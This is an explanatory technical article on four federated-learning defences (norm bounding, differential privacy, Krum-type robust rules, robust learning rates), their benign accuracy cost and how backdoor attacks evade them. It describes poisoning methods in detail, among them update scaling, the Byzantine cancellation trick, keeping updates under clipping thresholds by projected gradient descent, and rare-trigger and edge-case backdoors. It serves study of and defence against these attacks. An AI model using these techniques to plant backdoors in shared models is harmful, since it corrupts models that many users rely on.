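# Norm Bounding, Differential Privacy, Krum and Robust Learning Rates: Four Defences for Federated Learning and Their Cost in Accuracy

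## Federated averaging, attacks on it, and how the cost of a defence is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions holding it. Each client, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the useful training data includes everything a person types, even passwords.

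Because the raw data never reaches the server, the server cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and a single bad update can spoil the model for every client. Norm bounding, the clipping and noise of differential privacy, Krum, and the robust learning rate are four well-known defences that change how the server combines updates. Each also changes the model when every client is honest, and the accuracy lost depends heavily on how much the honest clients' data differ.

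### One round of training

At the start of round t the server holds the current weights of the model, wₜ, a list of d numbers. It picks some clients at random and sends them wₜ. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, put the realistic scale for phones at ten million users or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 of them in a round. Each chosen client then trains on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on that batch, and repeats. After one or more passes over its data, client k sends back the difference between its new weights and wₜ. That difference is its update, Δₖ. The server finishes the round by moving the model along the average update:

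wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σ mₖΔₖ) / (Σ mₖ)

Here mₖ is the number of training examples on client k, both sums run over the clients in the round, and η is the server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

Averaging the weights of neural networks does not obviously produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of a pair was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either of them. In FedAvg, all clients in a round start from the same weights, wₜ.

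A malicious client can increase its weight mₖ by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, therefore gives every client the same weight. Other experiments weight clients by dataset size, so two papers that both compare a defence with "FedAvg" may have different baselines.

### Why one client can set the average

A model with one parameter can show the problem. Seven clients take part in a round, with equal weights and η = 1. Four honest clients hold similar data and send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two other honest clients hold data unlike the majority's and send -1.0 and -1.2. The seventh client is an attacker and sends 10. Without the attacker, FedAvg would take a step of 0.33, the mean of the six honest updates. The attacker's update raises the mean to 1.71, which is larger than any honest update.

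The attacker could do a good deal better than 10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can dictate the result of any weighted sum. Suppose the server computes λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ, with no weight equal to zero, and the owner of client n wants the result to be some vector U. The client sends

Δₙ = (U − λ₁Δ₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the other terms cancel, leaving exactly U. In the example every weight is 1/7 and the honest updates add up to 2.0, so an attacker who wants an average of -5 sends 7 × (-5) − 2.0 = -37. A model with millions of parameters is no safer, since the attacker repeats the subtraction for each one. Reweighting the clients does not help either, unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, and for that it would have to know who the attacker is.

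Blanchard and colleagues call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. Their proof assumes the attacker knows all the other updates. Real attackers rarely do, but late in training they hardly need to, because honest updates are then small and the attacker can treat them as zero. Sun and colleagues describe an attack that relies on this approximation. The attacker trains a model w* with the behaviour it wants and sends β(w* − wₜ), where β cancels the server's division, so the new shared model is close to w*. With equal weights and η = 1, β is the number of clients in the round.

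### What attackers aim for

In an untargeted attack, a client tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, for example by reversing the sign of its honest update before sending it. The drop in accuracy eventually reveals the attack. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs and fails only on inputs that the attacker chose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word.

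The racing stripe is a semantic backdoor, meaning that its trigger is a feature of the scene and the attacker need not alter the photograph. A trigger-pattern backdoor responds to a particular arrangement of pixels, which someone must add to each input when the model is in use. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced backdoors on inputs that look easy to classify but hardly ever occur in the training or test data. Sun and colleagues point out that honest clients who hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs pull the model back towards the right answer. Few honest clients hold examples of a rare input, so a backdoor on one is more likely to survive.

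Attacks also differ in size and timing. An attacker who expects only one chance sends a single, greatly enlarged update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the backdoor task with one attacker in one round. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, their attack needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50%, while poisoning the training data alone needed 400. But an update multiplied by the number of clients is conspicuously large. An attacker who controls many clients can instead send updates of ordinary size over many rounds, so that their effect accumulates. Dao and colleagues found attacks in the literature that last a single round, use one attacker at regular intervals, or continue over a long window. A rule that stops one oversized update may do nothing against a long series of small ones, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without the attack schedule.

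### Why honest updates differ

In the simplest mathematical setting, every honest client draws its examples from the same distribution. Their updates then differ only by chance, and cluster more tightly when each client uses more examples. Blanchard and colleagues assume this of their honest workers. McMahan and colleagues instead assumed that one phone reflects one person's habits, so no client's data represents the whole population, and that some clients hold far more data than others. Such data is called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

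Some test datasets come with natural divisions. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, records who wrote each one. Sun and colleagues made each of 3,383 writers a client with roughly 100 images of digits, so the clients differ in handwriting. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical data that keeps its original division by hospital or region. In one skin-lesion dataset, the largest of six centres holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%, and several centres have no examples of some rare lesions.

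Many studies instead divide an ordinary image collection among the clients. The crude method gives each client only one or two classes. To cover a continuous range of skew, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, Dir(αp), which generates random shares that add up to 1. Here p is the overall class mix and α is the concentration. As α grows very large, every client gets the overall mix, and as α approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. Accuracy falls at low α even without an attacker. In the paper's most skewed settings, FedAvg reached 30.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against 86.0% for centralised training. Adding momentum to the server's step, so that it carries over part of earlier steps, raised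 the 30.1% to 76.9%. Comparing a defence with FedAvg on the same split and with the same optimiser therefore isolates the accuracy lost to the defence, whereas a comparison with centralised training would also include the accuracy lost to heterogeneity.

The meaning of α also depends on the formula used. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by a uniform class mix, so with ten classes α = 0.5 puts 0.05 on each class. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) puts the full α on every class. With ten classes, its α = 0.5, which it describes as severe heterogeneity, is equivalent to α = 5 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues. At α = 0.5, the standard deviation of a class's share across clients is about 24 percentage points under the first convention and 12 under the second. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that some studies do not state their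 degree of skew at all. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies test a single non-IID setting, although the same defence can behave very differently under another split.

### The unusual honest client

Heterogeneity makes defence hard. In the example, the server receives seven numbers and isn't told which are honest. The 10 is easy to spot, but the honest -1.0 and -1.2 also lie well away from the other four. A server that keeps only updates close to the majority moves the model by 1.05, the mean of those four, whereas the mean of all six honest updates is 0.33. The two honest clients it excludes then have no influence on the model. If the server accepts a wide enough range of updates to include them, an attacker can also send -1.2 and have it accepted.

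The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that robust rules can make. They can reject useful updates from minority clients, or accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a more extreme example of the first error, with no attacker. An odd number of clients each hold either +1 or -1, in almost equal numbers, so the true mean is close to 0. Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) each return +1 or -1, ignoring nearly half of the clients.

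### Measuring what a defence costs

The benign cost of a defence is the clean accuracy it loses against FedAvg when no client is malicious. Measuring it takes two runs without an attacker, one with FedAvg and one with the defence configured as it would be in deployment. Malkani, for example, left the server set to guard against one or two attackers when there were none. Dao and colleagues also trained a model from scratch under each defence with no attack. Karimireddy and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits with 20 clients and unequal class sizes. When every client had the same data distribution, plain averaging reached 98.79% accuracy and Krum 97.95%. When the data differed between clients, averaging still reached 98.75% but Krum fell to 89.90%, which raised Krum's benign cost from under 1 percentage point to nearly 9.

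The cost of a defence has to be measured without an attack, because a run under attack mixes that cost with the defence's benefit. In the seven-client example with the attacker present, FedAvg's step misses the honest mean by 1.38, and a rule that keeps only the four majority clients misses it by 0.72. When the attacker is removed, FedAvg's error falls to zero, but the rule's error is still 0.72.

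No aggregation rule can prevent all of the accuracy loss under attack, because a client that turns malicious stops contributing its honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the damage done by the attack with a third run, in which that client is absent and the remaining clients process the same batches as before. The drop in accuracy from the clean run to this one is due to the missing data, and any further drop under attack is due to the attack. When the largest centre attacked in the skin-lesion data, the missing data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points under robust rules that ignore client size, and the attack for only 2.3 to 3.8.

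Accuracy under attack is nearly useless on its own for measuring backdoors, because a successful backdoor leaves it intact. The relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of backdoor test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. This rate varies from round to round, so Dao and colleagues report its average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its highest value, and the number of rounds it stays above 50% after the attack stops.

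Average accuracy can look acceptable even when some clients get a model that is useless to them. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the robust rules which fell below 90% in their test without attackers had learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model can score that high only if the test data are skewed too. Accuracy on the worst-served clients reveals this failure, and it too should be reported both with and without an attack. *FUSE* (2026) reports the mean accuracy of the worst-served 10% of clients for clean training and for each of seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, a defence called H-nobs, which screens updates by their length, scored 67.34% on this measure in clean training, the same as the undefended baseline. Under the sign reversal attack, H-nobs scored 0.35% and the undefended baseline 66.94%.

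The worst-served client can be one of the larger ones. In Malkani's tests, median-type rules that ignore client size gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease data, that was the smallest of the four, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training records, but in the breast-cancer and skin-lesion data, the rules tended to discount the larger institutions.

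## Norm bounding: limiting the length of each update

An attacker who wants to take over the model in a single round has to send an unusually large update. In the seven-client example, pulling the average to -5 required an update of -37, while no honest client sent an update longer than 1.2. Norm bounding caps the length of every update, so the server can weaken such an attack without identifying the attacker.

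### The clipping rule

The length of an update is its L2 norm, ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of its d squared entries. The server chooses a clipping threshold M and replaces each update with

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, M / ‖Δ‖)

An update no longer than M passes through unchanged. If an update is longer, the server multiplies all its entries by the same factor, which brings its length down to M and leaves its direction alone. With M = 5, the update (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3, 4). The server then averages as before, here with equal weights:

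wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (1/n) Σ clip(Δₖ)

A server could also discard every update longer than M instead of clipping it. Sun and colleagues begin with this version, but they assume an attacker who knows M and never exceeds it, in which case discarding and clipping give the same result. Discarding works better against a careless attacker who exceeds M. With M = 1.2 in the seven-client example, it removes the update of 10 and leaves the honest mean of 0.33. But honest clients with unusually long updates lose all influence under discarding, while clipping preserves the direction and some of the length of those updates.

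### How far one client can move the model

With equal weights, client k adds clip(Δₖ)/n to the average, a term of length at most M/n. Compared with sending all zeros, a client can therefore move the average by at most M/n per round, in any direction. Together, f clients can move it by at most fM/n, which is M times their share of the clients in the round. The server learning rate η scales the resulting change to the global model.

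If the server instead weights updates by reported dataset size, a client with a share s of the total weight can move the average by up to sM. Clients can exaggerate their dataset sizes, so a server that clips updates must also cap the weights or make them equal.

In the seven-client example with M = 1.2, clipping reduces the attacker's update from 10 to 1.2 and leaves the other six unchanged. The updates now sum to 3.2, for an average of 0.46. The honest mean is 0.33 and FedAvg's step was 1.71, so clipping cuts the error from 1.38 to 0.12. If the attacker sends -37 to bring the average to -5, the clipped average is 0.11. Whatever the seventh client sends, the average stays between 0.11 and 0.46. Without the attacker, no update exceeds 1.2, so the server takes the same step as FedAvg.

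This limit applies to one round, and an attacker who returns can push in the same direction again. With M = 3 and 30 clients, one attacker in every round can shift the model by 0.1 each time, or by as much as 10 over 100 rounds. If the honest clients' updates undo a fraction c of the accumulated shift in each round, the shift levels off at M/(nc), where each new push equals the correction. For c = 5%, that is 2. If the honest data is unrelated to what the attacker is changing, c is zero and the shift grows for as long as training continues.

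### Two experiments on the same digits

Sun and colleagues ran the experiment that established norm bounding as a defence against backdoors. In each round the server drew 30 of the 3,383 EMNIST writers, and each trained a small image classifier for five passes over their own digits. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. With 30 target writers, this backdoor covered about 300 images. Honest clients could hold some of them with the correct label.

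One attacker took part in every round and knew M. It trained by projected gradient descent, repeatedly pulling its weights back to within a small distance of wₜ so that its update still had a length of at most M after the attacker enlarged it. Sun and colleagues tried thresholds of 3, 5 and 10. At M = 3 the backdoor largely failed, with almost no effect on the main task, because nearly every honest update was shorter than the threshold. In most rounds 90% of them were shorter than 2. At M = 5 clipping was not enough by itself, and they needed to add a little noise as well. They also found that the attack weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of clients, or when it targeted more writers at once.

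A second experiment on the EMNIST digits went the other way. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, used the same network architecture and made 10% of the 3,383 clients corrupt. The server sampled 1% of clients in each of 500 rounds, so a round had about 34 clients and, on average, three attackers. The attackers stamped a small plus sign on half of their images of the digit 1, labelled those images 7, and then trained for ten passes over their data. Honest updates had lengths of about 1.5 to 2, and all clients, honest or not, kept their updates within M during training. Without added noise, the final results were:

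| Clipping threshold M | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 96.7% | 99.5% |

Even a threshold of about one-seventh the usual length of an honest update left the backdoor intact. The backdoor also survived when a copyright sign or an Apple logo replaced the plus sign, with success rates of at least 99.4% at every threshold. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points at M = 0.25. Clipping probably accounts for nearly all of this drop, since FedAvg reached 98.5% both with and without attackers. Ozdayi and colleagues did not run the clipped server without attackers, which would have measured the loss from clipping directly.

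The two results are compatible because the backdoors differ. Sun and colleagues' attacker had to make the model misread ordinary 7s while honest clients were teaching it to read 7s correctly. The attacker needed an enlarged update to outweigh the honest ones, and clipping removed the enlargement. No honest client has images with a plus sign in the corner, so hardly anything in the honest updates opposes the link between the plus sign and the label 7. In the simple model above, c is close to zero. Ozdayi and colleagues conclude that trigger-pattern backdoors are strictly more powerful in federated learning, because the attacker need not enlarge the update.

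Lowering M further does not help either. Once M is below the length of nearly all updates, the server shortens honest and malicious ones alike, and the attackers' share of the total stays at about 10% whether M is 1 or 0.25. The lower threshold mostly slows training. There were also about three times as many attackers as in the earlier experiment. Neither study varied the type of backdoor and the number of attackers separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

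### Choosing the threshold

The simplest choice is a fixed M, based on the lengths of honest updates in a trial run. This value does not carry over from one task to another. With the same network architecture, Ozdayi and colleagues saw honest updates with lengths of around 6 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 1.5 to 2 on EMNIST. A fixed M can also become too loose, because honest updates shrink as the model converges. A threshold that fitted the early rounds later lets an attacker send an update several times longer than anyone else's.

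A server that can see the individual lengths can instead recompute M each round, for instance as their median. An attacker's enormous update then affects M no more than any other update longer than the median. In the seven-client example, the median length is 1.1 and the clipped average is 0.44. However, the server shortens about half of the updates even when every client is honest. A higher quantile shortens fewer honest updates but tolerates fewer attackers. If M is the 90th percentile and attackers make up more than 10% of the clients in a round, they can set M themselves. To avoid sudden jumps, the server can also adjust M gradually from the previous round's value, raising it when too many updates exceed it and lowering it when too few do.

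*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) derives a threshold M from theory for centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point, such as an earlier estimate of the average. It sets M in proportion to ρ/√δ, where ρ is the typical spread of honest updates and δ is the share of Byzantine clients. In a rough calculation, this threshold balances two errors. Attackers can shift the average by up to δM, and clipping honest updates can shift it by at most about ρ²/M, so a smaller M reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal when M = ρ/√δ, and each is then ρ√δ. With ρ = 1 and 4% attackers, M is 5 and each error is 0.2. With no attackers, M becomes infinite and the server averages the updates without clipping.

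The proof assumes that honest updates come from one distribution, and the server needs the values of both ρ and δ. When clients hold different data, ρ, the best threshold and the remaining error all increase.

### How clipping biases the average

If all honest updates have the same length, clipping scales them equally and the average keeps its direction. When lengths differ, clients with long updates lose influence. These tend to be clients whose data the current model fits badly and clients that take more training steps in a round.

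Suppose three honest clients train a model with one parameter, w, and the best values of w for their data are 1, 1 and -2. Each client's update moves w all the way to its own best value. At w = 0 the updates are 1, 1 and -2, which cancel, so FedAvg stays at 0, the mean of the best values. A server that limits updates to length M = 1 shortens the -2 to -1, so the average update is 0.33 and w moves towards the two clients that agree. Training continues to raise w until it reaches 0.5, where the updates are 0.5, 0.5 and -2.5. The server clips the -2.5 to -1, and the three updates cancel. More rounds of training do not correct the error, because the server shortens the same client's update every time.

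This model settles at w = 1 − M/2 when M is below 2, and at the mean, 0, when M is 2 or more. As M approaches zero, w approaches 1, the median of the three clients' best values. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the result from an average towards a majority vote, and the third client's distance from the shared model grows from 2 to nearly 3.

A loose threshold may not measurably reduce accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 1,000 clients and reported 86.6% accuracy both with plain averaging and with norm bounding. But that figure is an average over the whole test set, so a small group of clients with long updates could lose accuracy without changing it much.

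### Adaptive robust clipping

Some researchers clip updates before passing them to a robust rule such as the median, instead of averaging them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that a fixed threshold gives mixed results in this role. They spread MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, very unevenly over ten honest clients and added three attackers. A fixed threshold of 2 protected training when the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, and failed completely when they trained on wrong labels. (In these experiments clients send the gradient from one training step, not the result of several passes.)

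They also proved that clipping to a fixed threshold breaks a standard robustness guarantee. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group of n − f inputs, the squared distance between the output and the group's mean is at most κ times the group's average squared deviation from that mean. Suppose all honest clients send 3. Their deviation is zero, so a robust rule has to return 3. If the server first clips every input to length 1, it can return at most 1, so the rule is not robust for any value of κ.

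Their remedy, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the threshold by rank. The server sorts the inputs by length, computes

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one down. With n = 7 and f = 1, k is 1. In the seven-client example, the server cuts the 10 to 1.2, the length of the next longest update, and arrives at the threshold used earlier without anyone having to choose it. With 30 clients and f = 3, it shortens five.

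If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, k is at least f. The k + 1 longest inputs then include at least one honest one, so attackers cannot push the threshold above the longest honest length. Allouah and colleagues proved that applying ARC before a robust rule keeps it robust and at most triples κ. But k depends only on n and f, so a server that guards against attackers shortens the k longest inputs in every round, even if every client is honest.

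Allouah and colleagues tested ARC with four robust rules against five untargeted attacks. For each attack they took the highest accuracy the model reached during training, and reported the lowest of these five figures. On CIFAR-10, with 17 clients, one of them malicious, and a Dirichlet concentration of α = 0.2, the four rules scored between 41.2% and 51.6% without clipping and between 67.0% and 69.4% with ARC. At α = 0.075, where the clients' data differ more, the range rose from 13.7%–40.7% to 59.9%–62.7%. Averaging with no attacker reached 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075. On MNIST, with one attacker among 11 clients, ARC made little difference at α = 0.5 or above, but at α = 0.1 it raised two of the rules from below 65% to nearly 98%.

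These scores somewhat overstate practical performance, since a server under attack would not know which round had the best model. The gain also depends on good initial weights. When these were five times their usual size, accuracy was around 10% with or without ARC. All the attacks were untargeted, so the results are not evidence that ARC stops a backdoor attack that uses updates of ordinary length.

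### Are simple bounds enough in practice?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that norm bounding is enough to protect large deployments. Earlier research on attacks had assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and research on defences up to 50%. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a large network of hacked ones, and then keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make more money from bank fraud. The paper puts the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who only tamper with training data, and 0.01% for those who control the update itself.

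At these shares, even plain averaging still worked, though it lost some accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with 0.1% of clients poisoning their data, and to 82.9% with 0.01% sending manipulated updates. With norm bounding, no attack on any of the three datasets lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point, even though the attackers knew the threshold and scaled their updates to match it. Clipping also takes little computation. The work grows in proportion to the number of clients, which may reach 5,000 in a production round, whereas for a rule that compares every pair of updates, such as Multi-Krum, it grows with the square of that number.

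The fM/n bound explains much of this. With 0.1% of clients malicious and M = 3, attackers can move the average by at most 0.003 per round, compared with 0.1 for Sun and colleagues' one attacker in 30. Small shifts can still add up, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran one test for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points with norm bounding, and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter.

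All these attacks were untargeted. Clipping works best against such attacks because an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to counteract the updates from every honest client. *Attack of the Tails*, by contrast, studies edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. In one example, attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has plenty of aeroplanes, but none in that airline's colours. In another example, they labelled 7s from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as 1s.

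With one attacker taking part in every tenth round, these backdoors succeeded despite norm clipping on CIFAR-10 and on tweet sentiment classification. Attackers who controlled their own training used projected gradient descent to keep their updates within the threshold. Attackers who could only change their data produced longer updates, which the server clipped, but they still built up the backdoor over many rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded. When honest clients held half of the rare images with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly effective.

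*Attack of the Tails* also proves a theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, deliberate change causes a model to misclassify. Suppose a change of size at most ε is enough to fool the model on each of N chosen inputs. Then, under a technical condition on the network, an attacker can plant a backdoor on those N inputs by changing the weights of one layer by at most ε√N/s, where s measures how distinct the inputs are at that layer. Ordinary neural networks are easy to fool with small changes, so small weight changes that plant a backdoor tend to exist, and a threshold low enough to block them would also block honest learning.

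Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, made a similar case for text models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Their attacker trains as an honest client would, then changes only the embeddings of a few meaningless trigger strings such as "cf". Honest texts do not contain these strings, so honest updates barely change their embeddings and do not cancel the attack. In a test with 100 clients, one of them malicious, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, Yoo and Kwak chose a clipping threshold of 0.5, which did not reduce clean accuracy. Clipping at that value disrupted the backdoor somewhat during training, but the backdoor ended up nearly as strong as without clipping. Tighter thresholds weakened the backdoor but also lowered clean accuracy. Clipping did weaken a simpler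 attack that used the same triggers but let the poisoned data change all the weights.

Neither study refutes Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument under the conditions it assumes. The edge-case attacks used 0.5% to 1% of clients, at least five times the share that *Back to the Drawing Board* considers realistic for poisoned data and at least 50 times its limit for manipulated updates. Yoo and Kwak's backdoor worked over 90% of the time with 0.1% of clients on a simple sentiment task, but they did not use clipping, and they accept that real shares may be far smaller. The two studies do undermine any extension of the argument from untargeted attacks to backdoors, because when honest clients' updates do not counteract a backdoor, a smaller share of attackers mainly delays it.

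The argument that attackers are too few to matter also fails in a small federation. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, a single malicious one is 10% of the clients and can move the average by M/10 each time, 100 times as far as attackers with a 0.1% share. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. Clipping adds little to these safeguards.

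## Differentially private optimisers: clipping plus noise

Clipping still lets small malicious updates accumulate over many rounds, and the plus-sign backdoor survived every threshold that Ozdayi and colleagues tried. A server can also add random noise to the average of the clipped updates, in the hope that the noise will mask the small malicious ones.

The combination of clipping and noise comes from privacy research. A trained model can reveal details of its training data. For example, a keyboard model might complete a sentence with a phone number that only one person ever typed. Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one client, which also makes it harder for one client to poison the model. But the noise also interferes with learning from honest clients, and when few clients take part in a round, it can reduce accuracy far more than clipping does.

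### DP-FedAvg step by step

DP-FedAvg adds clipping, noise and a running privacy total to FedAvg. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks clients at random, so that every client has the same probability q of taking part.
2. The chosen clients train and return their updates, which the server clips to length M.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zM to each of the d entries of the sum, divides by n and moves the model.
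4. A calculation called a privacy accountant works out the total ε spent so far. Training stops when the total reaches a limit that the operator set beforehand.

The third step, written out, is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (1/n) · (Σ clip(Δₖ) + N(0, z²M²I))

where N(0, z²M²I) stands for d independent draws of noise. The noise multiplier z compares the noise with M, the most that one client can add to the sum. Privacy depends on z. Accuracy depends on how much noise is left after the division by n, which is a standard deviation of zM/n for each parameter.

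In the seven-client example with M = 1.2, clipping brought the average under attack to 0.46, against an honest mean of 0.33. With z = 1, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1.2/7 = 0.17, which is larger than the 0.12 error the clipped attacker causes. If only the six honest clients take part, the standard deviation is 0.20, and about one step in twenty goes in the wrong direction. With 700 clients in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.0017.

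The formal guarantee compares two populations that differ by one client. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the client level if, for every such pair and every set E of possible trained models,

Pr[model from population 1 is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model from population 2 is in E] + δ

At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. At ε = 1, one can be up to 2.7 times the other, and at ε = 8, nearly 3,000 times. δ allows for rare failures of this bound and should be much smaller than one divided by the number of clients.

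Each round reveals a little more about the training data, so ε grows during training. Adding up the values for each round overstates the total, and modern privacy accountants compute tighter bounds. They also account for the random choice of clients in step 1, which lowers ε because an observer who does not know which clients took part learns less about each of them. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, calculated the effect for a variant that protects single training examples, with a third of the clients in each round. After 200 rounds, the total ε was 0.87 when the calculation included the random choice and 2.70 when it did not.

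### Central, local and weak differential privacy

DP-FedAvg as described uses central differential privacy. The server sees the individual updates before it adds noise, so clients have to trust it. Malicious clients cannot interfere with the protection, because the server does the clipping and adds the noise after it receives their updates.

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything, so clients don't have to trust the server. If each of n clients adds noise with standard deviation zM to its update, the noise in the average has standard deviation zM/√n, instead of zM/n when the server adds it. With 100 clients, that is ten times as much noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) uses a local version in which each client clips the gradient of every training example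 and adds noise at every training step. This version hides whether one example was in a client's dataset, whereas the central version hides whether the client took part at all, so the same ε means different things in the two versions.

The difference also matters for poisoning, since one client can hold many poisoned examples. On a two-digit image task, Xie and colleagues could guarantee robustness to roughly 1,250 poisoned images under client-level privacy if a few clients held them all, but to only about 12 under example-level privacy with a similar ε.

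Weak differential privacy clips updates but adds too little noise to give a useful privacy guarantee. Sun and colleagues introduced it purely as a defence. In their EMNIST experiment with M = 5, adding noise of 0.025 to each parameter weakened the backdoor further without hurting overall accuracy much. They call 0.025 the variance in the text, but a plot labels it σ, which usually means standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation of the noise in an average over 30 clients, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.75 and z is 0.15. A single client could then contribute up to nearly seven times the noise's standard deviation, far too much for the noise to hide. The privacy loss also accumulates over the rounds, and weak differential privacy doesn't limit the total.

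### DP-FTRL: noise that cancels across rounds

Random sampling is hard to arrange with phones. A phone typically trains only while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server has to take whichever phones are available, and a privacy calculation that assumes random selection is not justified. Google researchers developed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) for this. It needs no random sampling, only a limit on how often each client takes part.

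In DP-FTRL the server computes each new model from the sum of all clipped updates since training began. It arranges the rounds in a binary tree and adds a separate draw of noise to the total for each round, each successive pair of rounds, each successive block of four, and so on in powers of two. To release the sum after seven rounds, the server combines the noisy totals for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, which contain three draws. If it added fresh noise in every round, as in DP-FedAvg, the sum would contain seven independent draws, one for each round. After round 8 the server needs only the total for rounds 1–8, which contains one draw. Moving from the seventh model to the eighth therefore removes the three earlier draws and adds a new one, so the noise in successive steps is correlated and partly cancels.

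Each update now enters several blocks, so each draw must be larger for the same privacy. Over 1,024 rounds, an update enters 11 blocks, so each draw needs 11 times the variance. After 1,023 rounds, the sum contains ten draws with a total variance of 110 units, compared with 1,023 for independent noise, so the standard deviation is about a third as large. This comparison assumes that each client takes part once and ignores the privacy that DP-FedAvg gains from random sampling. With that gain included, DP-FedAvg may need less noise than DP-FTRL. Later versions of DP-FTRL reduce the noise further by replacing the tree with correlations chosen by an optimisation procedure.

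### Why privacy limits poisoning

Suppose honest training has probability p of producing a model that contains a certain backdoor. If a malicious client joins, (ε, δ)-differential privacy caps that probability at e^ε · p + δ. The cap holds for any update the client might send and any schedule of attacks, as long as the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

For k malicious clients, one can apply the definition k times, adding one client at a time. This gives the group privacy bound

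Pr[backdoor] ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The factor grows exponentially with k. At ε = 1 it is 2.7 for one client, 20 for three, 148 for five and about 22,000 for ten. If p is 1 in 1,000 and δ is negligible, three attackers can raise the probability to at most 2%, and five to at most 15%. For seven or more, the bound exceeds 100% and so places no limit on the probability. The δ term also grows, and with ten attackers a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.13. Keeping the factor for ten attackers at 2.7 would require ε = 0.1 and roughly ten times as much noise.

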